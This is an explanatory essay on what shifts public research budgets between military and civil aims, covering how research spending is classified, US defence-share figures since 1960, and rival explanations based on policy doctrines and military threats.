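# What moves public research funding from military aims to commercial or safety aims

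## How public research money is counted by purpose

Public research funding is the money governments spend on research and development (R&D), whether in state laboratories, universities or private firms. Governments almost always attach an aim to it, such as a better missile, a cure, a cheaper power station, a stronger export industry or more knowledge. The balance among these aims has shifted several times since 1945. In the United States, 81% of federal research money went to military aims in 1960, 49% in 1979 and 69% in 1986.

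Scholars disagree about what causes a reorientation, meaning a lasting change in the shares of a public research budget that go to different aims. Some point to new ideas about why a state should pay for science, others to foreign threats, trade rivals, domestic politics or accidents. The figures for these shares are less reliable than they look.

### From the vote to the statistic

A public budget goes through several stages, and a research statistic counts the money at one of them. The *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the rulebook for research statistics from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, distinguishes seven stages: early forecasts, the ministries' requests, the proposal to parliament, the first vote, the final vote with any additions during the year, the commitments that agencies enter into, and the payments. The OECD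 asks countries to base their final figures on the final vote and advises against using commitments or payments. The final figures therefore show what a legislature set money aside for, and the scientists who receive the money may describe its purpose quite differently.

In the United States, Congress passes two kinds of law about a research programme. An authorisation establishes or changes the programme and may name a sum, but it provides no funds. An appropriation provides the funds, in the form of budget authority: legal permission to sign contracts and award grants up to a ceiling. A programme can hold a generous authorisation and have little to spend, so an authorised sum is poor evidence that any money has moved. The main American series, in NCSES's *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026), has counted budget authority since 1978. (NCSES is the National Center for Science and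 Engineering Statistics, part of the US National Science Foundation.)

The defence share is the part of government R&D spending whose stated aim is military. Nobody in Washington votes on this share, and the federal budget has no research account. Most research money sits inside general programme funding, and the White House budget office asks every agency with more than $10 million a year of research to report the amount. Statisticians then add up the figures from 25 agencies. The share therefore results from many separate decisions about missiles, hospitals and space stations, and a change in it may not reflect any government decision to rebalance research.

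### Fourteen aims, one per project

The OECD compares countries' public research funding using government budget allocations for R&D (GBARD), which it divides into fourteen socio-economic objectives: exploration of the earth; environment; space; transport, telecommunications and other infrastructure; energy; industrial production and technology; health; agriculture; education; culture, recreation, religion and mass media; political and social systems; general advancement of knowledge through university block grants; general advancement of knowledge from other funds; and defence.

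Each project counts once, under its primary objective. The OECD gives the example of a fuel cell that a defence ministry funds so that soldiers have power in remote places. The funding counts as defence, even though the engineering is energy research. An aircraft project that a government backs mainly for its air force, and partly in the hope of exports, also counts as defence. Dual-use research, which serves both military and civilian ends, therefore has no separate category.

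Commercial aims do not quite have a category of their own either. "Industrial production and technology" covers only industrial research that is not part of another objective, such as energy or defence. In the United States, it accounted for $2.3 billion of the $199 billion total in fiscal year 2024. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, observed in the early 1990s that federal policy had rarely made economic development an explicit goal, on the assumption that firms would pick up whatever was useful from defence, space and health research. GBARD also leaves out tax relief for companies that do research, so a government could greatly increase its support for commercial research through the tax system without changing the shares.

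Safety has no heading either. Research on pollution belongs under environment, research on preventing industrial accidents belongs under health, and research on safer reactors presumably belongs under energy, along with research on cheaper reactors. Finding out whether money has moved toward safety therefore requires looking at individual programmes within the fourteen objectives.

The American budget uses a different list of 20 functions, 16 of which contain research. To separate defence from other research, NCSES counts nearly all of the Department of Defense's research as national defence, even where it has a secondary purpose such as health, and adds the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons research. The OECD's rule is stricter, at least as written, because it classifies civil research funded by a defence ministry, such as research on weather or medicine, under civil objectives.

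### Four ways to reach the same share

Suppose a government spends 100 on research, 60 of it on defence and 40 on civil aims. Ten years later, the defence share has dropped to 50%. At least four different sequences of events could explain the drop.

| | Defence | Civil | Total | Defence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| Defence declines | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50% |
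| Civil research grows | 60 | 60 | 120 | 50% |
| Transfer of 10 to civil aims | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Relabelling of 10 as civil | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |

If defence declines from 60 to 40 and civil research stays at 40, the share falls ten points though no money has moved. Civil scientists are exactly as rich as before. If civil research grows, they are half as rich again and the military has lost nothing. A transfer takes money from one aim and gives it to another. Relabelling gives the same research a new stated aim, and its row in the table is identical to the transfer row, which is the awkward part: totals alone cannot tell them apart. Somebody has to read the footnotes or the programme documents. (Whether the work itself changes along with its label is a separate question.)

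The American record has clear cases of growth, decline and relabelling. Between 1960 and 1966 the defence share fell from 80.9% to 49.2%, the largest fall in the series, even though defence research rose from $6.1 billion to $7.5 billion. The share fell because civil research grew more than fivefold, mostly through the space programme. The president's budget for 2026 proposed cutting defence research by 3% and civil research by about a third, which would raise the defence share from 51% to 61% even though defence research would receive less money.

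Reclassifying programmes can look like a change in funding. In NCSES's *Federal funding for R&D and R&D plant, by budget function*, energy research drops from $2.4 billion to $0.9 billion in 1998, while general science rises by almost the same amount, $1.4 billion. According to a footnote, the government had reclassified many Department of Energy programmes from energy to general science. Research at the Department of Homeland Security changed headings in 2004, 2007 and 2013. The 2013 change returned it to a heading it had left in 2007.

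Transfers are harder to find, but totals limit how large they can be. Unless new money refilled the side that lost, a transfer cannot exceed the smaller of one side's loss and the other's gain. From 1981 to 1983, funding for civil research fell by $1.5 billion and funding for defence research rose by $6.5 billion. Even if all the money cut from civil research went to defence, it would account for less than a quarter of the rise.

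The defence share of public research funding can also fall briefly without a lasting shift toward civil aims. The 2009 stimulus law added $18.7 billion of research money, almost all of it civil, and the defence share fell from 59.0% to 52.1% in one year. In 2010 it rose back to 58.3%.

### The American series since 1960

The figures below are in billions of dollars, without any correction for inflation, so a flat line in the table is a real decline.

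| Fiscal year | Defence | Civil | Defence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 80.9% |
| 1966 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 49.2% |
| 1979 | 13.8 | 14.4 | 48.9% |
| 1986 | 36.9 | 16.3 | 69.3% |
| 2000 | 43.2 | 40.4 | 51.6% |
| 2016 | 80.2 | 70.2 | 53.3% |
| 2017 | 57.5 | 69.8 | 45.2% |
| 2024 | 105.7 | 93.7 | 53.0% |

The share fell steeply in the early 1960s, stayed near half until about 1980, rose to its peak in 1986 and then fell, mostly in the decade after the Cold War. The preliminary figure for 2025 is 51.3%, which excludes the extra money Congress approved that summer in a separate budget law. Small differences between sources are normal. For 1970, for example, the National Academies give 58% and NCSES gives 52%.

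The fall between 2016 and 2017 comes from a change in definition. In July 2016 the White House budget office narrowed its definition of development to "experimental" development. This excluded demonstrations for particular users, preparations for production and, mainly, what the Department of Defense calls operational system development, which is the upgrading of weapons already in service or approved for full production. NCSES's *Inflation-Adjusted Federal Budget Authority for R&D Totals $151 Billion* warns that later figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. The idea behind the change dates back to at least 1995, when the National Academy of Sciences proposed leaving the production, maintenance and upgrading of large weapons out of the federal science budget, as Boesman (1998) describes in *Some Perspectives on the Changing Role of the U.S. Government*.

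Comparing defence research figures from different editions of the same report can be misleading. The Congressional Research Service fact sheet *Government Expenditures on Defense Research and Development* puts US spending at $55.4 billion in 2017, while an earlier edition put the 2016 figure at $78.1 billion. A reader comparing the two would conclude that the country had cut military research by 29% in a year.

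NCSES has estimated figures from 2000 onward under the narrow definition, using the GBARD objectives. On that basis, the defence share rose slightly between 2016 and 2017, from 42.7% to 43.5%. The comparison between 2000 and 2024 changes more. The table above shows nearly equal shares, 51.6% and 53.0%, but under the narrow definition throughout, the share rose from 44.4% to 53.2%. Alternatively, adding operational system development and a small software programme back into the 2024 figures gives roughly 63%, a level the old series last reached around 1990. Both methods put the 2024 share about ten points above the 2000 share.

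Most of that rise came between 2022 and 2023, when the recast share increased from 44.6% to 51.7%, so it is too early to say whether the rise will last. No recast exists for the years before 2000, so nobody can compare the 1986 peak with today's figure on the narrow definition.

### Britain, France, Germany and Japan

No other rich democracy has given defence as large a share of its research budget this century as the United States. According to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018*, Britain's defence share was 35.6% in 2000, 18.2% in 2010 and 16.4% in 2015. In the same years, France's share was 21.4%, 14.7% and 7.2%, and Germany's was 7.8%, 5.0% and 3.1%. Japan's was 4.1% in 2000 and 4.8% in 2010.

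The defence share of Britain's public research funding halved between 2000 and 2010. The board's percentages imply that defence funding fell by a little over a quarter, in dollars adjusted for purchasing power but not for inflation, while civil funding grew by nearly 80%. If civil funding had stayed flat, the same defence cut would have lowered the share only to about 28%. The share kept falling after 2010, and the 2020 figures in *Government expenditure on research and development in selected OECD countries*, a table from the German research ministry (BMFTR), imply that it was 7.7%.

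The direction has since changed. The OECD (2025) reported that defence research budgets grew by 75% over the past decade, nearly twice as fast as R&D spending overall, although public spending on energy research grew just as much. In 2024, government research budgets across OECD members fell by 4.1% after inflation, while the defence part of those budgets rose by 1.2% (OECD, 2026). Defence research grew by 11.5% in the European Union and by 17.9% in Japan, and energy and environmental research fell by 8.0%. Defence's share of the total therefore rose, but the OECD's totals do not show whether governments moved money to defence from other research or only spared defence from the cuts.

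### Most defence research money is not for research

In a defence budget, "research" covers a wide range of activity. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2018) lists the department's budget codes, which run from 6.1 for basic research and 6.2 for applied research, through prototypes and system development, to 6.7 for operational systems. In 2024 the whole account came to $148.1 billion. Basic research received $2.6 billion and applied research $7.6 billion, together about 7% of the total. Prototypes and advanced components took $39.7 billion, and operational system development, which no longer counts as R&D, took $50.6 billion.

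The National Academies estimated in the early 1990s that roughly 90% of defence R&D money paid for the development, testing and evaluation of weapons and other systems with no civilian market. Civil R&D budgets are divided quite differently, so defence's share depends heavily on which kind of research one counts. In 2024 defence received 53% of all federal R&D money and 6% of the money for basic research.

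This makes the defence share a poor guide to what happens in laboratories. Defence spending on prototypes and advanced components fell by $3.7 billion between 2024 and 2025, on preliminary figures. That drop is larger than the department's entire budget for basic research, and the total alone doesn't show whether any researchers changed funders. Over decades, the military's share of university research funding can also diverge widely from its share of the whole research budget. Defence agencies paid for 60% of federally supported academic research in 1954 and roughly 8% in the mid-1980s, by the National Academies' count. The defence share of all federal research money fell much less, from 84.9% in 1955 to 67.5% in 1985.

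## The view that doctrines change first and money follows

Most histories of science policy explain shifts in the aims of public research funding by changes in doctrine, the accepted view in a given period of why the state should pay for research. In these accounts, governments funded physics in the 1950s because it might help win a war, and microelectronics in the 1980s because it might help win markets. Ministers first change their minds about what research is for, and the shares of the budget then change to match. If this view is right, anyone who wants public research to serve a new aim should begin by persuading ministers of it.

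The view explains quite well how ministries organise and defend research. It does much worse at explaining how much of the money is military.

### Dividing up the years since 1945

Harvey Brooks, a physicist and government adviser, gave the simplest version of this view in *National Science Policy and Technological Innovation*. He divided American policy into three periods: the Cold War from 1945 to 1965, social priorities from 1965 to 1978, and industrial competitiveness from 1978 to the mid-1980s, when he was writing. Jean-Jacques Salomon, who ran the OECD's science policy division from 1965 to 1983, gave much the same account of the industrialised countries in the United Nations University's *The expansion of modern science and technology*.

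Velho (2011), in *Conceitos de Ciência e a Política Científica, Tecnológica e de Inovação*, distinguishes four "paradigms": science as the engine of progress, as both solution and cause of problems, as a source of strategic opportunity, and for the good of society. The labels predate her article, since Eizaguirre (2015), in *El discurso sobre las políticas de ciencia y tecnología*, lists three very similar ones from a 1985 work by Stuart Blume. Beatriz Ruivo asked in 1994 whether such periods were "phases" or "paradigms". Bellavista, in *Políticas para la ciencia, la tecnología y la innovación*, draws on Ruivo and several others to describe a sequence from trust in self-governing science, through state priorities and a short revolt in the late 1960s, to technological innovation.

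Elzinga (2003), in *Some Current Changes in the Conditions of Research*, attributes one doctrine per decade to the OECD. Schot and Steinmueller (2017), in *Three Frames for Innovation Policy*, identify three "frames", meaning interpretations of past experience that shape what policymakers think they can do next.

| Doctrine | Dates | Why the state should pay | What brought it to an end |
|---|---|---|---|
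| Strength and growth | Brooks: 1945–65. Salomon: to 1968–69. Velho: to the early 1960s. Elzinga: 1960s. Schot and Steinmueller: from 1945 | Discoveries help in the contest with the Soviet Union and turn, in time, into products and jobs | Brooks: revulsion at the Vietnam War, the environmental movement. Salomon: détente, campus revolts, Vietnam, doubts about growth. Schot and Steinmueller: stronger foreign competition, and poorer countries that failed to catch up |
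| Social needs | Brooks: 1965–78. Salomon: 1968–69 to about 1973. Velho: 1960s and 1970s. Elzinga: 1970s. Schot and Steinmueller: no such period | Research can solve problems of health, cities, energy and pollution, including those that technology caused | Brooks: worry about lost competitiveness. Salomon: the oil crisis, unemployment, foreign competition |
| Competitiveness | Brooks: from 1978. Salomon: from the 1970s. Velho: 1980s and 1990s. Elzinga: 1980s. Schot and Steinmueller: from the 1980s | A country's firms need new technology, and close links with universities, to hold their markets | Schot and Steinmueller: climate change, and inequality that growth did not cure |
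| Social challenges | Velho: 21st century. Schot and Steinmueller: roughly since 2007 | Research should help to change whole systems, such as energy or transport, for the sake of sustainability and fairness | Not over |

The accounts disagree most about 1970, when Brooks and Salomon see a change of doctrine but Schot and Steinmueller see the growth doctrine continuing, with regulators added. In the latter account, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), on pesticides, and the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972) pushed governments to create or strengthen regulatory agencies, while the reasons for funding research stayed much the same. That one history includes a whole epoch missing from another suggests that doctrines are hard to date to the year.

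In a 1995 chapter, Aant Elzinga and Andrew Jamison described four policy cultures: bureaucratic, academic, economic and civic. Their members are, roughly, officials, scientists, business people and citizens' movements. All four cultures exist at once, and each has its own idea of what science is for. On their account, a new period begins when a different culture becomes the most influential.

Several of these historians helped make the doctrines they describe. Salomon ran the OECD division that drafted many of them, Brooks chaired the group behind the OECD's best-known report on the subject, and Schot and Steinmueller helped found a consortium that promotes their third frame. They may therefore overrate the effect of doctrines, but they also saw first-hand how the doctrines were made.

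### How an idea could move a budget

The strongest version of this view holds that a doctrine loses credibility when events make it look inadequate. By 1970, for example, Americans had walked on the moon and seen riots in their cities, and few problems still looked solvable with more rockets. On this account, international bodies then supply a new doctrine to all their members at once, through reports, meetings and statistical manuals. Ministries adopt its language, create agencies and programmes to match, and ask for money to fund them. After some years, the shares of the budget shift.

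The best evidence for this view is that governments changed quickly and in similar ways. When the OECD held its first ministerial meeting on science in 1963, only a handful of member countries had a minister specifically for science. Three years later, Salomon recalls, most did. These countries had different armies, industries and governing parties, so domestic causes alone do not easily explain why they changed at about the same time. Velho argues that national policies resemble each other because the dominant idea of what science is tends to be international. In Velho's account, the OECD spread that idea among rich countries, while UNESCO and the Organization of American States spread it in Latin America.

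The OECD's reports followed the concerns of their time. A 1963 report treated science and technical education as ways to increase growth. *Science, Growth and Society* (1971), known as the Brooks report after its chairman, said that "science policy is in disarray because society itself is in disarray" and urged governments to anticipate the harms of technical change as well as its benefits. Most industrialised countries then followed the United States in setting up offices for technology assessment, which study the likely effects of a technology before it spreads. In 1980 and 1981 the OECD was writing about slower growth, employment, microelectronics and international competition.

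Statistical definitions also helped spread doctrine. The OECD's manual for research statistics separates basic research, applied research and development, and Elzinga argues that these definitions worked as norms. Officials who have to report spending under a category soon put someone in charge of it. Many countries came to organise their institutions along the manual's lines, giving curiosity-driven work to research councils and the rest to agencies for defence, health, energy or housing.

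The resemblance may have a simpler explanation. Eizaguirre reports that Ruivo pointed to the shared difficulty of organising, regulating and using research. Governments that face the same problem may choose the same solution without anyone having persuaded them to.

### Bush's report and the military money of the 1950s

Accounts of the growth doctrine usually start with *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a 1945 report by Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed America's civilian-run wartime research office. President Roosevelt had asked him how the lessons of the war could serve health, new enterprises, jobs and living standards, in a letter that, according to Brooks, Bush had drafted himself. The report proposed that the government pay for basic research in colleges and universities, help train young scientists, and let the institutions doing the work choose their methods and topics.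 A single agency would support all such outside research, including military and medical research.

Brooks calls the report the charter of American science policy, which seems right as a description of how research was funded. Agencies awarded contracts and grants to the best-qualified institutions, whereas money for agricultural research had been spread across the states. Universities kept a good deal of control. But the single agency never came about. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950 to support basic research and science education, while the armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health funded research for their own missions.

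By Brooks's count, space, defence and military nuclear programmes took more than 90% of federal research funds in the early 1960s. Until about 1965, he writes, even the purest science was presented to Congress as part of the race with the Soviet Union. He also thinks that without the Cold War, which he calls an accident, the government would probably have dismantled the wartime contracting system. Bush's doctrine explains why a physicist in 1955 could choose her own problem, but not why the money so often came from the navy.

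Some of the doctrine also dates from after 1945. Historians often credit Bush with a "social contract" between science and the state, but he never used the term, and Elzinga describes it as a construction of the 1980s. The same doubt applies to the "linear model", in which basic research leads to applied research, then development, then products. *The Linear Model of Innovation* accepts the possibility, following work by the historian David Edgerton, that later writers supplied this sequence and that Bush's report only partly reflects it. If so, policymakers in the 1950s could hardly have followed the finished textbook version as their doctrine.

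### What Nelson and Arrow justified

Around 1960, economists gave the state a more precise reason to fund research. Moses Abramovitz (1956) and Robert Solow (1957) had found that growth in labour and capital explained only a small part of the growth in output, and Solow attributed the rest to technological change. Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) then concluded that markets would produce less scientific knowledge than society wants, because a firm that pays for a discovery cannot stop its rivals from using it.

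Suppose a research project costs C and brings total benefits worth B, of which the firm that pays for it can keep a fraction a. Society gains whenever B is greater than C, but the firm gains only when aB is greater than C. Every project for which C lies between aB and B is therefore worth doing but will not find a private funder. If the cost is 10, the total benefit 30, and the firm's share 8, the firm would lose 2, so it declines, and society forgoes a net gain of 20. Economists call this a market failure, and a public grant can correct it.

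Schot and Steinmueller explain that the argument covered only discovery and invention. Economists assumed that firms could keep the returns from later stages, through patents, secrecy or being first, so they saw no reason for the state to pay for those stages. The algebra is also the same for a missile and a vaccine. It gives a government a reason to fund research that firms neglect, but its only basis for preferring one public aim over another is the size of B, which ministers can judge more or less as they like.

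The timing is also a problem for this view, because federal research spending had been growing by up to 15% a year after inflation since the late 1940s, more than ten years before Nelson and Arrow supplied a justification for it. Even so, the economist Kenneth Flamm, writing in Issues in Science and Technology's *Shaping Science Policy*, credits their work with prompting new interest in federal research funding in the 1960s and changing what American conservatives could respectably believe. In the 1920s a conservative could hold that the government should protect patents and otherwise keep out of science. By 2000, Flamm thought, hardly any conservative economist would deny that the government should support basic research.

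The clearest case of doctrine changing before funding is the Reagan administration's cut to energy research. In 1981 the administration announced that federal research should concentrate on risky, long-term work that firms avoid, and that pilot and demonstration plants should be left to the private sector. Energy's share of federal research funding fell from 10.5% in 1981 to 4.9% in the plans for 1984. But the administration kept funding the Clinch River breeder reactor, even though it was a demonstration project, and reversed a proposed cut to aeronautics. Civil research as a whole was shrinking, so the doctrine may have determined where the cuts fell more than whether there would be any.

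### The dates beside the budgets

If doctrines move money between military and civil aims, the defence share of public research funding should change direction when the doctrine does, perhaps after a delay, but the American data don't show this pattern.

The steep fall in the defence share in the early 1960s took place almost entirely within the Cold War epoch. It came mostly from the growth of the space programme, which was justified by the contest with the Soviet Union. The largest reorientation since 1945 therefore happened without a new doctrine. In the next epoch, that of social priorities, the accepted reasons for research turned from arms to human needs, but the defence share stayed near half. After 1978 competitiveness became the leading theme, yet the defence share climbed to its peak in 1986.

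A defender of the doctrine view can answer, with some justification, that social priorities changed the civil budget instead. According to Brooks, space fell from 23.9% of federal research money to 15.1% between 1969 and 1976, while energy rose from 2.1% to 7.9% and health from 7.2% to 11.3%. But the 1973 oil crisis may explain some of the increase in energy research, and Brooks attributes the growth of health research to the popularity of biomedicine and an effective coalition in Congress.

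The dollar amounts are harder on the doctrine. The table below puts Brooks's figures in billions of 1972 dollars, which removes inflation.

| Aim | 1967 | 1972 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 12.4 | 9.2 | −3.2 |
| Space | 6.6 | 2.7 | −3.9 |
| Everything else | 5.0 | 5.2 | +0.2 |

Defence and space lost $7.1 billion a year between them, while all the other aims together gained $0.2 billion, so almost none of the lost money can have gone to social needs. Brooks traces the squeeze to President Johnson's attempt to pay for the Vietnam War and his domestic programmes at once. Salomon held that the years of questioning brought no reduction in strategic and prestige research in the leading countries, and that governments had barely tried to redirect research toward social problems when the economic crisis stopped them. He was wrong about the reduction, at least for the United States, but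 close to right about the redirection, though he had professional reasons to think otherwise.

The Brooks report also came late. By the time it appeared in 1971, American defence and space research had been declining for about four years, and Brooks himself later dated the start of the social period to 1965. The report may well have encouraged technology assessment, but it cannot have started the shift, which was already half over.

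Research funding did eventually shift in line with the doctrine of competitiveness. Rycroft, Kash and Adams (1995), in *Technology Policy*, observed that federal research priorities had recently moved away from national security and toward industrial competitiveness, and the defence share did fall after 1986. It would be odd to call this a delayed effect of the ideas of 1978, since the defence share first rose by twenty percentage points and the delay ended at about the time the Soviet Union collapsed.

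A better defence is that budget shares are the wrong place to look for this doctrine's influence. The Nixon administration tried in the early 1970s to revive American industry with government-funded technology, but this produced little beyond some small programmes. In its 1978 study, the Carter administration deliberately turned to indirect means such as patent and antitrust policy, and the competitiveness laws of the 1980s followed that approach. Such measures can change what firms do without shifting money between the headings of the research budget. Anyone who defends the doctrine this way can still say that it influences policy, but must give up the claim that it sets the balance of public research money.

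Comparing countries gives a similar result. In 2000 the defence share was more than four times as high in Britain as in Germany or Japan, though all three governments had been reading the same OECD reports for decades. Salomon points out that the victors of 1945 had forbidden Germany and Japan to invest in military activities, a constraint unrelated to any doctrine of science policy. Elzinga and Jamison found both convergence and difference. Bellavista cites their chapter for a convergence of theoretical approaches across countries, and Velho for the point that decision-makers in different organisational structures answer the same questions differently. According to Velho, critics of the convergence thesis accept that countries share a rationale and some instruments but say that each allocates money by its own criteria.

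### Frames, rival visions and leftovers

In *Mobilizing innovation for sustainability transitions* (2018), a paper about climate policy, the innovation economist Jan Fagerberg makes a preliminary distinction between the practice of innovation policy and the theories, or frames, that people use to understand, develop and justify it. He says that Schot and Steinmueller deal mainly with the theories. The term "innovation policy" dates from about 1980, but governments had long practised it under headings such as science, defence, health or industrial policy. A history of frames may therefore show when scholars began to describe a practice, rather than when the practice began.

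Schot and Steinmueller largely grant this. They say that parts of the second frame existed for years without anyone spelling them out, and that in that form they had more influence on what governments did than on what theorists wrote. The theory of national innovation systems fits this pattern, because Christopher Freeman and others developed it in the late 1980s partly to explain how Japan had already caught up. Schot and Steinmueller still maintain that frames matter, because a familiar frame makes some proposals look legitimate and others eccentric. That is plausible, since a minister defending a budget line needs a reason that colleagues will recognise. But their concession puts theory after practice in the cases where theory would have to come first for the doctrine view to hold. Countries that copied a policy from abroad are a partial exception, since they received the theory and the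 model together.

David Hart's *Forged Consensus* (1998) raises a different difficulty. Hart studied American policy from 1921 to 1953 and found several doctrines rather than one that could change. Conservatives wanted the state to protect intellectual property and otherwise stay out. Associationalists, chief among them Herbert Hoover, wanted publicly supported, privately controlled institutions to supply information that markets lacked. Reform liberals wanted to break up concentrated economic power, and in the late 1930s the antitrust lawyer Thurman Arnold went after firms that used a few key patents to block new technologies. Keynesians wanted the government to stabilize the economy but disagreed about whether it also had to support technology. Supporters of the national security state put military technology first.

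Hart argues that the policies of the early 1950s came from a coalition between the security camp and the Keynesians. In his account, what later writers call the postwar consensus was a deal, and the losing visions remained available. Flamm thinks Hart could have made this point more strongly, since the decades after 1953 look to him nothing like the smooth execution of an agreed plan. This is a serious problem for the periodisations, because if several doctrines are always available, the existence of one of them cannot explain why money moved in 1966 or 1981. An explanation also has to show why that doctrine's supporters won in that particular year.

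Defenders of the doctrine view can draw part of their reply from Flamm's own criticisms of Hart. Flamm finds Hart's five categories too sharply divided. Hart has Bush move from associationalist to one kind of Keynesian and then to another within about fifteen years, and Flamm doubts that Bush would have accepted any of these labels or changed his opinions so abruptly. He also faults Hart for leaving out Nelson and Arrow, whose work changed the terms of the debate between the camps. Competing visions can therefore coexist while their shared assumptions change. Ruscio (1994), in *Policy Cultures*, makes a compatible claim about the United States, where differences between the norms of government and those of science produce a policy culture that limits what the government can do and shapes which questions reach the agenda. Ideas can affect policy by ruling out options, even if they don't determine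 which option is chosen.

Old doctrines also survive the arrival of new ones. Schot and Steinmueller accept that a new frame need not replace its predecessors and that actual practice mixes them. Brooks says that his epochs overlap, and that Bush's arrangement between science and the state was still remarkably intact forty years later. His figures give this limited support. General science, the heading closest to research for its own sake, took between 3.3% and 4.1% of federal research money in every year he lists from 1969 to 1984, while the fashionable reasons for research changed.

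Older frames persist alongside newer ones, which makes the doctrine view more accurate but harder to test, because almost any budget will match some mixture of three or four frames. A frame explains a shift in funding only if one can say why it gained influence when it did. The scholars who divide this history into periods attribute the changes to a war, an oil crisis, student revolts, foreign competition and a warming climate (see the last column of the first table above), and very few of those are ideas about science.

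## The view that military threat sets the balance

Wars and foreign rivals appear repeatedly among the events that ended one doctrine and began the next. This suggests a simpler explanation, that governments pay for military research when they feel threatened and for other research when they don't. Economists who study defence research often take this for granted. It explains the large increases in research money since 1945 quite well, but it explains the split between military and other research less well, partly because much of the money prompted by a military threat goes to civil agencies.

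### How an alarm becomes a budget

In an ordinary year a government gives each research agency roughly what it gave the year before, and an agency that wants much more has to take it from another. A war or an enemy's new weapon makes it politically dangerous to refuse such requests, so the government raises the limit on total research spending. It then creates a new agency, often because people blame the old ones for being caught by surprise. The new agency hires staff and signs contracts, which gives firms, universities and legislators a reason to protect it. When the threat fades the agency stays, with a budget well above the old level. Economists call this a ratchet. On this view, other aims gain a larger share of funding only when the threat recedes, and even then slowly.

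The Second World War set the model for later military funding of American research. *NSF and postwar US science* (Blevins, 2025) reports that the wartime research office under Vannevar Bush spent nearly half a billion dollars on 2,300 contracts with 321 companies and 142 academic and non-profit organisations. *The Cold War, Technology and the American University* (Douglass, 1999) estimates that by 1945 the federal government was paying for 83% of American research in the natural sciences. The office closed after the war, but the government continued to contract with universities for research.

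Brooks recalls that after the First World War the United States dismantled much of its scientific apparatus, and that many Americans regarded military contractors as "merchants of death". The Cold War began almost immediately after the Second World War, so it's hard to tell whether the wartime arrangements would have lasted without it. Brooks also says that such institutions often turn to supporting fundamental science and training in peacetime, so they can outlive a threat without continuing to do military work.

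### Korea and Sputnik

American military research spending roughly doubled after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, from about $650 million in fiscal 1950 to about $1.3 billion in 1952. The defence share of federal research spending had little room to rise, because the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission already accounted for 90% of the $1 billion budget in 1949–50, according to Blevins. The war enlarged the whole budget but left its proportions roughly unchanged. It did hold back civil science somewhat, as Congress gave the new National Science Foundation (NSF) only $225,000 for its first year. Blevins attributes the small sum to the war and to competition from agencies that already funded research.

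On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The rocket that carried it frightened Americans because it could presumably carry a hydrogen bomb as well. In February 1958 the US government set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) inside the Department of Defense to run space and missile-defence projects that the army, navy and air force had been fighting over. That autumn the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened as a civilian agency and took over much of the space work. Its budget grew from about $330 million in 1959 to more than $5 billion in 1965.

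NASA is also an example of how an agency gains defenders. It grew out of an older aeronautics committee that did 98% of its research in its own laboratories. Within a few years, Brooks writes, NASA was contracting out more than 80% of its research and development to private companies, so cuts to its budget would also hurt those companies.

The NSF was underfunded during the Korean War, but Sputnik nearly tripled its budget, to $132.9 million for fiscal 1959. Its education programmes alone received $62.1 million, over $12 million more than the whole foundation had received the year before. Douglass writes that Congress rejected about 50 bills for student loans and scholarships in 1956. In 1958 it passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided such loans and which, as its title suggests, supporters got through by presenting it as a defence measure.

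President Eisenhower had long doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and resisted calls for a massive increase in military spending. Douglass describes a recession, a president in his last term, and two parties blaming each other for the humiliation. Eisenhower agreed to appoint a full-time science adviser and to spend more on education and research. The threat made a large response almost unavoidable, but left open what form it would take. It also sped up a trend that had already begun, since federal research contracts with universities had risen from $169 million in 1955 to $229 million by early 1957.

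American civil research grew rapidly in the early 1960s, through both the Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis, which counts against the claim that civil aims have to wait for the military threat to recede. Most of that growth was for the space race, so the steepest recorded fall in the defence share of American research funding was largely a response to the Soviet space programme.

### The build-up of the 1980s

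The next large rise fits the view much better. Defence research began growing again in 1977, under President Carter, and grew faster after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and the election of Ronald Reagan a year later. In 1972 dollars, it rose from $9.2 billion in 1972 to $12.1 billion in 1984, with $16.1 billion planned for 1986, according to Brooks's figures. It passed its 1967 peak only in 1985. Civil research shrank after 1980, so this time defence's share of research funding rose along with the amount spent on it.

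In March 1983, Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. It received about $1.4 billion in fiscal 1985 and about $2.8 billion in 1986. The 1986 sum was less than a tenth of the $36.9 billion that went to defence research that year, and the build-up had begun about eight years before SDI received its first large sums. SDI is better evidence for the later steps of the mechanism, because the office that ran it continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. It was renamed in 1993 and again in 2002, and still exists as the Missile Defense Agency.

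NASA also survived, but funding for space research fell by more than half after inflation between 1967 and 1972, despite the agency's many contractors. Agencies created in response to an alarm seem much more likely to stay open than to keep their share of funding.

### Anthrax and Ukraine

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Funding at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research on defence against biological weapons grew from roughly $50 million in 2001 to about $1.6 billion in 2004, and stayed near that level for years. A 2004 law set aside another $5.6 billion over ten years, mainly to buy vaccines and drugs. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory.

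Most of this biodefence research counts as health in the statistics because the NIH is a health agency. As with NASA, fear of an attack increased civil research spending. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists argued in an open letter that biodefence had also drawn funds away from research on germs that make far more people ill. The NIH replied that Congress had added the money for biodefence and would not otherwise have provided it. If the NIH was right, the microbiologists had failed to win new money rather than lost existing funds.

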